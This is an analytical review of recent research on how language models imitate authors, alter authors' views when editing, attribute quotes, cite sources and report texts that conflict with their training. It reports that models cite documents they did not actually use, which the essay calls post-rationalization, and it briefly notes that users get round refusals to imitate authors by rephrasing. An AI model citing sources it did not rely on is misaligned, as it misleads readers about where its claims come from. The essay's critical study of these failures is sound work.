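Copyright gives writers little protection against imitation because it covers their expression and not their style. Chakrabarty and colleagues therefore propose a compromise: developers could train general models on copyrighted books but would have to block imitations of individual authors, except for parody. They concede that users can often get around a refusal by rephrasing the request.

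Reports from July 2026 describe ChatGPT refusing to write in famous authors' exact style, which could still allow a looser imitation, such as a new piece with some of an author's general traits. In the experiment with the novelists, the instructions described Moshfegh's characters as amoral, frank and bleakly funny, which is about as much as a list of traits can convey. Prompted models had that description and 20 excerpts, but the experts still usually preferred the human imitation. An imitation based only on traits will therefore probably be closer to the model's usual prose than to the author's.

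A refusal of this kind doesn't prevent the errors that upset Angwin. She complained about advice that she would never give, and a chatbot can attribute such advice to her in its own prose. Extending the refusal to questions about a writer's views would be a mistake, because students and readers have good reasons to ask them. A plain summary with working links to what the writer said would serve them better, and it requires no imitation.

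## Editing an author's own essay

When someone asks a model to edit an essay, the author's view is already in the draft, and the model only has to preserve it. That should be much easier than imitating a writer or guessing a stranger's opinions. But mistakes may be harder to notice, because the edited essay still has the author's name on it and readers never see the draft.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) ran two studies in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. One compared essays that people wrote with and without a model's help. The other compared models' revisions of existing essays with the authors' own revisions.

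### Neutral essays about money

In the first study, 100 native English speakers in the United States wrote about whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly assigned 45 of them to write alone and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini, which they could use as much or as little as they liked. Twenty-eight of those 55 generated less than 40% of their text with the model, including 12 who refused to generate any. The other 27 were heavy users.

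GPT-4o then judged whether each essay argued that money leads to happiness, argued that it doesn't, or stayed neutral. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than among the people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, but the introduction's phrase "a 70% change in the argumentative stance" could easily be misread to mean that 70% of the essays switched to neutral.

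A rough reconstruction from the reported significance test suggests that about 42% of the control group and 71% of the heavy users wrote neutral essays, or around 19 people in each group. That is a difference of about 29 percentage points, but with groups this small the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 5 points to more than 50.

A bigger problem is that the heavy users chose to use the model heavily. Abdulhai and colleagues explain on the project's web page that they split the group because so many people had abstained, and that they did this before running their analyses. That stopped them from picking whichever split gave the best result, but people without a firm opinion may still be more willing to let a model write for them.

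The random assignment supports only a comparison between all 55 people who had access and the 45 who didn't. If the light users were neutral as often as the control group, about 56% of the 55 wrote neutral essays, compared with 42% of the 45. Chance could produce a gap of that size. If undecided people were more likely to become heavy users, the light users would be neutral less often than the control group, and the gap would be smaller.

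The published transcripts show that the neutrality could come from either the user or the model. One heavy user asked for an introduction arguing that people need money for their basic needs but that money alone can't bring true happiness, and GPT-4o mini wrote it. Another user requested an "objective" opening and then a "subjective" section, and finally told the model to reach a conclusion. The model concluded that the relationship between money and happiness is "multifaceted". This user never stated a view, so the model's noncommittal one went into the essay.

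Abdulhai and colleagues infer that the generated essays fail to convey people's actual opinions. The study can't establish that, because the questionnaire beforehand covered attitudes to AI and writing but not to money. The evidence about voice is better, since heavy users rated their essays as much less in their own voice and somewhat less creative than the control group did. Yet the two groups were about equally satisfied with their essays.

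### How far an essay moves

The second study avoids the problem that writers choose whether to use a model. It used essays that 86 university students wrote in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, arguing for or against self-driving cars. An expert commented on each draft, and the student then revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and asked for a general revision, a minimal edit, a grammar edit, a completion and an expansion.

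Two of these instructions have misleading names. The minimal edit instruction was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which invites a model to change every sentence. For the completion, the researchers told the model that the draft was only the first paragraph, although it was a whole essay. Large changes under these two instructions are weak evidence of how a model treats an author who asks for light corrections.

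To measure changes in meaning, the researchers turned each draft and each revision into an embedding, the kind of list of numbers that Jiang and colleagues used to compare models' answers. Subtracting the draft's numbers from the revision's gives the shift:

shift = embedding of revision − embedding of draft

The length of the shift shows how far the essay moved, and its direction can be compared with the directions of other essays' shifts. The students' own revisions produced small shifts in varied directions. The models' general revisions produced larger shifts, mostly in the same direction, and moved the essays into a region that contained no human essays. GPT-5 mini moved them farthest and Claude Haiku least.

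A shared direction is good evidence that the model contributed something of its own, because 86 different drafts with different faults shouldn't all need the same change. But it doesn't prove that the essays became more alike. Suppose each essay is scored on its support for self-driving cars and then on its formality. A skeptical essay might be at (1, 2) and a supportive one at (5, 2). If a model adds 3 to the formality of both, they move to (1, 5) and (5, 5). They have moved in the same direction, but they are still 4 apart in their support for self-driving cars.

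*LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (2026) draws a similar distinction for everyday messages that people polish with a model. If polishing tones every message down by the same amount, a reader who knows this can allow for it, but if strong and mild messages come out the same, the reader can't tell them apart. The study traces this loss to the removal of features such as shouting, profanity and repeated punctuation, which are crude but help to show how strongly someone holds a view.

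### A grammar edit that reversed a premise

The most striking example in Abdulhai and colleagues' study is the end of a skeptical essay. The student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so "perhaps" the country wasn't ready for the technology. Claude Haiku was asked to revise the essay for grammar, but it wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and that America will not be ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently enough to enjoy their advantages.

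The student's premise was that the advantages aren't big enough. The edit changed this to the disadvantages not being big enough, which is a reason to adopt the cars. The conclusion is still that America isn't ready, so the argument no longer makes sense. The new ending also turns the student's doubt about whether to adopt the cars into advice about when to adopt them, and the removal of "perhaps" makes the student sound more certain of a view they didn't hold.

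Claude Haiku also added a claim that the tension of the transition would last until production costs fell. That could have come from the expert's comments, which covered claims and evidence as well as wording. Such comments conflict with an instruction to fix the grammar. With one of the embeddings, adding the comments raised the average shift caused by GPT-5 mini's grammar edits from 0.013 to 0.042. But no sensible comment would have asked for the premise to be reversed.

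It is less clear how often this happens. Abdulhai and colleagues write that models frequently changed the author's conclusion, but they support this with examples, not a count of reversed positions among the 86 essays. Grammar edits also moved the essays much less than the other instructions did. Measured with the researchers' other embedding, which gives larger numbers, GPT-5 mini's grammar edits shifted the essays by about 0.05 on average, while its "minimal" edits shifted them by 0.24 without the expert's comments and 0.29 with them.

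GPT-5 mini's grammar edit of another essay from the collection went fairly well. In the essay, a student describes a car accident involving a roommate's friends, weighs the arguments for and against self-driving cars, and ends up wary of them and unwilling to buy one. The edit kept that conclusion, although it rewrote many sentences and added a new one at the end. The student's own revision changed the argument much more, adding a thesis that society shouldn't popularize the cars and new points about inattentive passengers and lost jobs.

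The author's revision isn't a standard for how much an editor may change. Authors are free to change their minds, and whatever they write is faithful to their views. A model that changed the essay as much could be giving the author views they don't hold.

GPT-5 mini's general revision of the same essay did roughly that. It kept the student's refusal to buy a self-driving car but added support for "continued development and careful integration" of the technology. The student had become more opposed, but the revision was cautiously favorable. It also added that impaired judgment and a lapse of attention were partly responsible for the accident. The student had listed tiredness, distraction and alcohol as things that affect drivers generally, but never said what caused the accident.

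The two studies therefore don't show a consistent shift toward neutrality. Heavy users' essays about money were more often neutral, while Abdulhai and colleagues describe the edited car essays as moving toward support for the cars. For a skeptic, cautious support with plenty of regulation may be a move toward the middle. But one student who already favored the cars got a general edit that took a side, calling continued investment and deployment "the responsible course". A consensus composite can lean to one side if the model's usual answer does.

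### One embedding, two readings

Some of the shared direction could come from the models' usual prose style, because an embedding of a whole essay reflects its subject, vocabulary and tone as well as its claims. In general revisions, the models used 40% to 60% fewer pronouns and at least 57% more adjectives, while the students' revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

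van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, used the same embedding model and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories, and the average similarity between originals and rewrites was between 0.84 and 0.90. Random pairs of stories scored 0.22. He concluded that the models had mainly changed the style and kept the meaning.

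Much of the disagreement comes from the comparison each study used. A rewritten story about a breakup will be closer to the original than to a random story about something else, so van Nuenen's scores mostly show that the rewrites kept the subject. Abdulhai and colleagues compared essays on a single subject, which makes changes in style easier to see, but neither comparison isolates the author's position.

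Very high similarity doesn't show that a rewrite has kept the author's argument either. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) summarizes an analysis by Zhivar Sourati and colleagues in which GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrote thousands of texts. The rewrites reduced the variation in writing complexity by 21% to 50%, but 87% of them scored above 0.95 for similarity of meaning. Those scores suggest that the general content survived. But swapping "perks" and "cons" in one sentence of a long essay would probably barely change its score, even though it reverses the argument. The reversal in the skeptical student's essay came from the kind of edit that changed the essays least.

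A direct check would be easy. Each reader could see either the draft or the edited essay, without knowing which, and write down what the author believes and how confidently. The author could then correct their answers.

### Asking for the author's voice

Abdulhai and colleagues used small models, which companies sell for speed and low cost. Van Nuenen tested some of the strongest models available in March 2026, and they still altered the style considerably. He tracked 13 features, such as contractions, commas and first-person pronouns. When he asked the models to improve a story while preserving its meaning, for each feature, all the models shifted the average in the same direction. Contractions fell by 31% and dashes more than quadrupled. Asking for a rewrite, with no mention of improvement, had almost the same effect.

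He also tried an instruction to preserve "the author's voice and emotional tone". The average size of the changes fell from 1.11 standard deviations to 0.76, but 85% of them still went in the same direction. The instruction limited what the models added more than what they removed. It cut the increase in emotional words by more than half but did little to stop the loss of first-person pronouns.

Some of the models' cuts affect the content. Words such as "because" and "therefore" became less common, even when the models were asked for the author's voice. Abstract nouns such as "realization" became more common when the models were simply told to improve the essay. As a result, the author's explanation of why something happened may be only implied in the edited version.

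Asking a model to preserve the author's voice could also backfire. One person had written about messaging a stranger who seemed upset and feeling "the purest form of happiness" at having made someone's day better. Claude Sonnet 4.6, told to preserve the voice, described the feeling as "Not proud, not accomplished—just genuinely, quietly happy," though the author hadn't denied being proud. The model invented a feeling, seemingly because it treated the instruction as a request for more emotion.

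An instruction to keep the author's voice doesn't cover the author's position, and none of these studies tested whether a model keeps that position when told to. Until someone tests this, an author can ask for a list of suggested corrections instead of a new version, and accept or reject each one. Light users in the money study, some of whom used the model only for feedback or information, rated their essays about as true to their own voice as people who wrote alone did. But the light users chose to work that way, so the method may not fully explain the result.

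### Editing the draft back

Another approach is to let the model write a draft and then restore the author's style by hand. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, tested this with 81 people on tasks such as wedding vows, apologies and eulogies. For each task, participants first listed the details they wanted to include. They wrote some pieces alone. For the others, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a draft from their list, and they spent at least two minutes editing it to sound like themselves.

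The researchers measured style with the same kind of authorship embedding that Gupta and Ishihara used on the Amazon reviews. Editing moved the drafts about half a standard deviation toward each participant's unassisted writing, and more toward that person's style than toward other people's. Some participants replaced "assistance" with "help", and one turned "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" into "an amazing man". But the edited texts were still much closer to the model's writing, and closer to other participants' edited texts, than to the participant's own unassisted writing.

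The participants didn't seem to notice. They rated their edited texts as no less representative of their style than those they wrote alone, and 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to work this way in future. They may have missed traces of the model's style, or the embedding may respond to features they don't care about. The gap is probably also somewhat exaggerated, because each participant's unassisted texts came from different tasks, and someone's apology and wedding vows would differ in style even without a model.

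The participants did check the content, and they reported correcting facts in about 31% of the drafts. One edit changed "Zoom" to "WhatsApp video call". They could easily spot such errors because they had written down what they wanted before the model produced anything. The heavy user who told GPT-4o mini to reach a conclusion about money and happiness had no such notes to check the conclusion against.

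## Crediting the right author

An edited essay still has its author's name on it, even if the editing changed the argument. A model can do the opposite and repeat someone's distinctive sentence or idea accurately without saying whose it was. The reader then can't look up the rest of the argument and may mistake one person's view for common knowledge. Silvello (2026), in *Data Citation for Large Language Models*, notes that scholars cite sources to give credit, record where something came from, and let readers verify it. Research on citation by language models has focused on verification.

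### Naming the author of a quote

*Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (Berman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) introduces AttriBench, a test of whether models credit short quotes to the right people. In the researchers' initial collection of 500,000 quotes, 82% of the authors were White and 64% were men. White men's names also had about three times as many Google results as Black women's. Because models recognize famous authors more easily, a simple comparison between groups would have partly measured fame.

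To avoid this, the researchers matched authors in sets of four, one from each group, with similar numbers of Google results. They took the same number of quotes from each author in a set. Matched authors typically differed in fame by a factor of about two, but the group averages were within half a percent of one another. One dataset has 7,964 quotes from Black and White men and women, and the other has 7,656 quotes from Asian, Black, Latino and White authors.

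Eleven models received each quote in two kinds of prompt. In the direct prompt, they had to name the author. In the indirect prompt, they had to respond in one sentence to "Briefly summarize the context in which the following quote was written".

Even with the direct prompt, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the right author for only about 25% to 27% of the quotes in the first dataset and 21% to 23% in the second. At least six of the other models stayed below 10% on both. The models had to answer from memory, so an assistant with a search engine would presumably do much better. They also rarely left a quote unattributed. GPT-5.1 gave no name for about 13% of the quotes in the first dataset, so it named the wrong person for about 60%.

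GPT-5.1 and Claude were about 10 points more accurate for White men than for any other group. Nine of the 11 models were at least twice as accurate for White authors as for Latino or Asian authors.

Google results are a crude measure of fame, but they correlated well (0.85 and 0.77 in the two datasets) with how often the authors' names appear in Dolma, a large open collection of training text. The researchers also searched for 3,188 of the quotes together with their authors' names. Black women's quotes appeared with their names slightly more often than the other groups' did, yet the models were least accurate for Black women. The gap therefore doesn't seem to be due to how often quotes appear online with their authors' names, and the experiment doesn't identify its cause.

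### When naming the author is optional

When asked directly, GPT-5.1 correctly named the novelist Alice Walker as the author of one quote, but it didn't mention her when summarizing the quote's context. Berman and colleagues call this suppression and measure it in two ways. Omission suppression is how often a model names no author in response to the indirect prompt. Evidence-conditioned suppression is how often it names the wrong author or none, even though the prompt now includes five quotes with their authors, one of which is the quote in question.

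| Model | Name supplied? | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | No | 47.1% | 60.3% | 59.8% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | 3.6% | 3.6% | 4.6% | 3.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | No | 25.8% | 36.0% | 35.5% | 40.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Yes | 4.7% | 4.6% | 4.5% | 6.2% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | No | 29.1% | 40.7% | 37.4% | 42.1% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | Yes | 15.1% | 20.7% | 21.1% | 25.6% |
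| GPT-OSS-120B | No | 71.1% | 78.7% | 76.6% | 81.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Yes | 15.3% | 20.2% | 20.1% | 26.4% |

Across all 11 models, omission suppression was about 10 points lower for White men than for White women and Black men, and 15 points lower than for Black women. Giving the models the author's name reduced the rates considerably. It nearly removed the group differences for GPT-5.1, but not for Llama-4 Maverick or GPT-OSS-120B. In the other dataset, GPT-5.1 still failed to name 12.1% of Asian authors, compared with 4.2% of White authors.

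A one-sentence summary of a quote's context needn't name anyone. It could reasonably say only that the quote comes from a wartime speech. Berman and colleagues accept this, and say they are measuring whether the decision to name someone varies by group. They also tried adding "mentioning the author if relevant" to the request. With the names supplied, every model then named the right author almost every time, in all groups. So the models could use the names but had mostly treated them as optional. "Suppression" is a strong word for what may be a fair reading of a loose instruction, but the loose instruction doesn't explain why naming would vary with the author's race or gender.

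When the prompt doesn't supply the name, a model that doesn't recognize a quote is right to leave the author out. Caution of this kind doesn't seem to explain the omissions, though. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 26.7% with the direct prompt to 13.0% with the indirect one, and it also named fewer people. About 31% of the names it gave were right in both cases. For Kimi-K2.5 the figure was about 25% in both cases. If the models had dropped the names they were least sure of, the remaining ones should have been right more often. (This is a rough calculation, because the software that looked for authors may have picked up other people mentioned in a summary.)

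The same figures imply that most of the omitted names would have been wrong, and omitting a wrong name doesn't take credit from the true author. The rates when the name is supplied are therefore better evidence of lost credit, and they are much lower.

### Support and use

Assistants that search for documents usually cite them, which should make credit easier. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) traces the usual standard for such citations to Attributable to Identified Sources, a 2023 framework by Rashkin and colleagues. A citation meets this standard if the source the model identifies supports the statement. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) argues that such support isn't enough, because a source can support a statement without having contributed to it.

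Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Germany, and the software supplies two documents. One states that the capital is Berlin, and the other praises Berlin's nightlife. The model could find the answer in the first document and cite it. It could also write "Berlin" based on its training and then look for a document that agrees, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The output is identical and the citation is correct in both cases, but in the second the document had no effect on the answer. If the model matched words carelessly, it might cite the nightlife document instead, but a reader could at least catch that error.

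If someone changes "Berlin" to "Bonn" in the first document, a model that relies on the document will answer Bonn, while one that relies on memory will still answer Berlin and may cite the document anyway. If a model does the same with an unusual thinker, it could attach a real page number to a blend of the field's views and make that consensus look like the thinker's own view.

Abbas and colleagues ran this kind of test on six small open models, mostly with dates. They replaced a date in every supplied document with one 18 to 40 years off and asked the question again. Depending on the model, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers they could classify still gave the original date. Within the Qwen family, the rate generally rose with size, probably because larger models memorize more. The four larger models attached a citation to 89% to 100% of the answers that gave the original date, about as often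 as when they had used the documents.

Automated support checks, in which another model judges whether a text backs up a claim, did no better than chance at identifying answers that a model had given from memory. The researchers attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with what they have written. But the cited document in the experiment no longer contained the date in the answer, and a careful reader would have noticed the mismatch, so the result also shows that the checkers were weak. If a document has not been altered, even a perfect checker would find nothing wrong.

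The rates also depend on how implausible the false date is. One Qwen model answered from memory 4.6% of the time when the date was two to five years off, and 16.3% of the time when it was more than a century off. It is sensible for a model to distrust a document that is wrong by a century, but not to cite that document for the correct date. The test shows which source the model uses when memory and document conflict, but not how much each contributes when they agree.

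Wallat and colleagues used a different test on Command R+, a model trained to cite. They copied a few words from the model's answer into another document and checked whether the model now cited that document. It did 12% of the time for random documents, 57% for relevant documents it hadn't cited before, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on 7-billion-parameter models and added a control with nothing planted. The control showed that figures like the 55% are misleading, because the model was already citing those documents. For relevant documents that the model hadn't cited, the planted words moved 9% to 15% of citations on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Three models trained further with rewards for correct answers did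 no better.

In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon instead. The added words put most of the answer into a passage about the Joker, so some of the changed citations may be less unreasonable than the test's design implies.

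### How often citations hold up

In deployed systems, researchers can usually measure only whether the cited source supports a claim. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected the AI summaries that appeared above Google's results for 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026. They split the summaries into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages didn't support 11.0% of them. About 4% of all claims conflicted with the pages, and the text the researchers could retrieve didn't address the other 7%. Better sources didn't make the claims noticeably more accurate.

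*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports much worse results for medical searches. Only 47.1% of the cited statements that its automated judge could score had support, and 20.8% of all statements were factual but had no citation. The two studies used different searches and judged support differently, so the gap between their results doesn't show that Google is that much worse at medicine.

Longer research reports have similar problems. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports. The leading models' links almost always worked and usually led to a relevant page, but the page supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, with Claude Opus 4.5 the most accurate. More searching lowered accuracy. As the limit on tool calls (such as searches) rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4 fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6 from 80% to 58%.

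The scoring was strict because the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some that the model may not have meant it to cover. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes another benchmark, on which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research agent to 94% for Claude with search.

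Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, studied where sources get lost in systems that divide the work among several agents. Some agents search and summarize, others turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Agents that handled one document at a time made mistakes in at most 15% of the sentences checked, while the agent that wrote the notes in Nvidia's AI-Q system made mistakes in 71%.

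Some mistakes occur when an agent relies on a note that has already lost its citation, so the claim reaches the final report without its source. AI-Q's orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports, and most of those were citation errors rather than invented content. The researchers then told the orchestrator to avoid uncited information and gave it original excerpts instead of notes. These changes raised the share of claims with adequate citations by about five percentage points, so some of the loss comes from how developers connect the agents.

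### Is uncredited reuse built in?

Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, argues that a model trained on scientific papers can restate their proofs and arguments in new words but keeps no record linking a passage to the documents behind it. When asked for references, it often invents them. It may also report that it searched for a result and couldn't find it, which leads the user to announce the result as new. Mossel calls this automated plagiarism and considers it "intrinsic to the generation process". He concedes that models sometimes credit their sources correctly and that common knowledge needs no credit.

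He is right that models don't store such a record, since they use the same parameters to predict everyone's text. But some uncredited reuse has simpler causes. In AttriBench, adding a few words to the prompt was enough to make models pass on the names they had been given. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) suggests that invented references may also be becoming less common.

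If developers publish the training data, software can also search it for sources afterward. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that finds word-for-word matches between an open model's answer and its training text. Such matching doesn't help much with Mossel's main worry, rephrased ideas. Even in computer code, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming variables and functions was enough to defeat the tool on longer passages.

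*InfiniSearch* (Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers, 2026) added related terms to the search. In its case study, the open model Olmo 2 answered a question about vicarious trauma, the distress of people who work with trauma victims. The older tool had matched the answer's list of symptoms to texts about nicotine and perfectionism. The new one searched the same 4.6 trillion tokens and found documents about vicarious trauma that supported the model's claims. This is only one example, and it shows which documents support the answer, not which ones the model learned it from. Mossel's claim that models can't generally recover their sources is therefore still largely right, especially for commercial models with secret training data.

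*All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) provides the best evidence on how often models reuse ideas. Thirteen experts searched for uncredited borrowing in 50 AI-written research proposals and papers, most of them produced with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They found that 24% either matched an existing method step by step or took a significant part of their method from a few earlier papers, and the earlier authors confirmed the overlap. The figure rises to 36% if we include cases where the earlier authors couldn't be reached.

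That is a lot of borrowing, but it doesn't show that borrowing is unavoidable, since the experts didn't flag most of the documents. There were also no human proposals for comparison, and experts told to look for plagiarism would probably find some in those too. The system behind most of the proposals began by retrieving related papers, so in some cases the model may have had the source in its prompt and could have cited it.

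A language model's user can credit the right author by finding out who published an idea first, without knowing which training documents influenced the answer. Similarly, a mathematician who independently rediscovers a published theorem still has to cite the earlier proof. The difficulty is recognizing the earlier work in different words. The system that Gupta and Pruthi used compared each proposal with the ten most similar papers it found and discarded only about 1% of the proposals. Every document the experts identified as a direct copy had passed this kind of check.

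## Reporting a text that departs from the consensus

A correct citation is of little use if the model misreports the cited text, which can easily happen when the text contradicts what the model learned in training. When Abbas and colleagues altered the dates in documents, small models sometimes gave the original date while citing the altered documents. Researchers have used similar alterations to measure how faithfully models report their sources and to learn what makes a model follow a text or ignore it.

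### Altering a document

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked six models 1,294 questions. They first asked each question without a document and recorded the answer. Then they took a document containing the correct answer and changed that answer by varying amounts. They multiplied drug doses and sports records by anything from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and replaced people's names with anything from a slight variant (Rob Greene for Bob Green) to a joke (Blob Lawnface). Finally, they asked the question again with the altered document and counted how often the model gave the altered answer.

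For example, GPT-4o answered from memory that the maximum daily dose of olanzapine in agitated adults was 20 mg. When given a document with the correct figure, 30 mg, it answered 30 mg. When the researchers changed the figure in the document to 45 mg, the model answered 45 mg, but when they changed it to 300 mg, it went back to 20 mg.

Across the whole set, models also followed a document less often the more it differed from what they had learned, and less often when they had been confident in their first answer. GPT-4o adopted a document's wrong answer 61% of the time on questions it had answered correctly from memory, compared with 31% for Claude Opus. When the document was right and the model's memory was wrong, both followed the document about 90% of the time.

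Wu and colleagues counted it as an error when a model followed a false document, but FaithEval, a benchmark that Ming and colleagues released the same year, counts it as correct. *aiXamine* (2025) describes three types of text in FaithEval's 4,992 items. Some don't contain the answer, so the model should reply that it is unknown. Others include documents that contradict one another, and the model should report the conflict. The rest contain claims that contradict common knowledge, and the model should still answer from the text. According to *HalluLens* (2025), models had particular trouble with the third type and often gave the common-sense answer.

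A model that ignored every false text would therefore do well on ClashEval's false documents and badly on FaithEval's. The two benchmarks test different tasks, so both scores would be valid.

### One paper, two questions

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) mention the example of the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. Suppose a model learned that a boulder thrown out by an asteroid impact made the grooves, and a user gives it a paper arguing that Mars's gravity made them.

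If the user asks what the paper argues, the answer is Mars's gravity, even if the paper's evidence is weak. A reply that boulders were the main cause and gravity contributed would blend the paper's view with the consensus and attribute the blend to the paper.

If the user asks what made the grooves, the paper is only one piece of evidence. Suppose everything the model learned favors the boulder by 4 to 1, and the paper's findings are twice as likely if gravity is the cause. The odds then fall to 2 to 1, so the boulder is still the better answer, with a probability of about 67%. A model that only repeated the paper would give the less likely answer. Ideally, the model would name the boulder as the likelier cause and mention the paper's different conclusion.

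### What the instruction changes

For simple facts, current models can switch between these tasks when a user tells them which one to do. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models questions such as who directed a certain film, along with a sentence naming the wrong person. With no further instruction, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence at least 98% of the time.

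He then tried two instructions on 100 of the questions. When he told the models to answer only from the document, all five followed the document every time. When he told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the document 6% of the time, Claude 8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 12%. Two open models followed it much more often, Llama 4 Maverick 51% of the time and DeepSeek V3 71%.

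These rates leave out replies that gave neither answer. The study's results, broken down by how well known each subject was, imply that about a third of Claude's replies and half of Gemini's gave neither under the second instruction, so ignoring the document didn't always produce the answer the models had learned. The questions were also often obscure. Without a document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the full set correctly, so the false sentence often didn't contradict anything they knew.

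The subject's familiarity made a clear difference when a model had already given its own answer in the conversation. GPT-5.5 switched from its earlier answer to the document's on 95% of questions about obscure subjects but only 71% of those about well-known ones. This suggests that a user who wants an account of an unusual text should ask for it before asking for the model's opinion.

None of these prompts was a question about what an author thinks. "Answer only from this document" is close, but following a sentence about a film director is much easier than following an argument through a paper. Sun and colleagues used whole passages, and GPT-5.2 did considerably worse. When told to rely only on the passage, it scored about 31 points lower on passages with an implausible claim, such as that the grooves on Phobos came from a dance party, than on passages that agreed with what it had learned.

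The model also relied on the passage when told to ignore it and use its own knowledge. It scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% when the passage made an implausible claim and only 33.7% when the passage made a plausible one. An unorthodox paper by a competent scientist is much more like the plausible passages, so a model could easily repeat its claims as fact to someone who wanted to know what is true.

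Contradictions had little effect when the task was just to copy the sentence that answered the question, so a sensible way to check a model's paraphrase is to ask it to copy the sentence in which the author states the thesis.

In a study by Sun and colleagues, one passage recommended motor oil for a toothache, and a model repeated this advice, as instructed. GPT-4o, the grader, marked the reply incorrect because the advice was dangerous. In a small check of 50 answers, agreement between GPT-4o and human graders was 0.79, compared with 0.90 among the human graders, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An automated test of source faithfulness could therefore penalize a model for accurately reporting an unorthodox author.

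### Mentioning the disagreement

A model can report a claim faithfully and also tell the reader that other evidence contradicts it. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested how often five recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, do this. They took 86 advanced questions in psychology, economics and health that every model could reliably answer, and generated a document arguing for a wrong answer to each.

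When the models answered a question after reading one of these documents, they usually gave the document's answer. Across these documents and two older benchmarks, only about a third of replies mentioned a conflict. The psychology documents misled the models most and prompted the fewest warnings. FaithEval's texts misled them least, presumably because the texts' claims were obviously false. Gemini and the two open models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of their replies.

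The researchers then gave the models more realistic tasks based on the false documents, such as updating personal notes or drafting an official leaflet. The models flagged the least plausible documents in nearly all replies, but flagged the most plausible ones in only about a quarter. The models themselves had rated the documents' plausibility, so an expert might have ranked them differently.

GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the false claim, while Sonnet 5 refused more often. Luo and colleagues rate correcting a claim above restating it, which makes sense for a health leaflet. But when someone asks what an author argues, a correction misreports the author unless the model keeps it separate from the author's claim. The models were worse at separating the two when the document was more formal, which is discouraging for anyone who uses them to read scientific papers.

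### Summaries that claim too much

A model trained on many discussions of a famous text can summarize it without using the text. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared summaries of 25 well-known books that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote from the full text with ones they wrote from memory. The full-text versions usually did better, but for a few works, including *Hamlet* and *Ulysses*, the versions from memory often did. Language models also judged the summaries, and they may have favored a familiar account of *Ulysses* over one based on the text.

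Most research papers are too obscure for this, but models' summaries of them can still be inaccurate. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested whether models state findings more broadly than the papers do. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, mostly of 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals.

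They looked for three ways a summary could broaden a result. It could turn a claim about the people in a study into a generic, a statement about a whole category with no "some" or "most". It could also change a finding from the past tense to the present, or turn a description into a recommendation. In one case, the original reported that two specific weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group.

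Twenty percent of the 100 medical abstracts already contained at least one of these kinds of broad conclusion. The table shows the share of summaries that did.

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |
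| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 2 | 19% | Not tested |

Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies made most of them worse, and nobody knows why. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest the instruction may have backfired, as it does when you tell someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test this. A lower temperature was associated with fewer broad conclusions.

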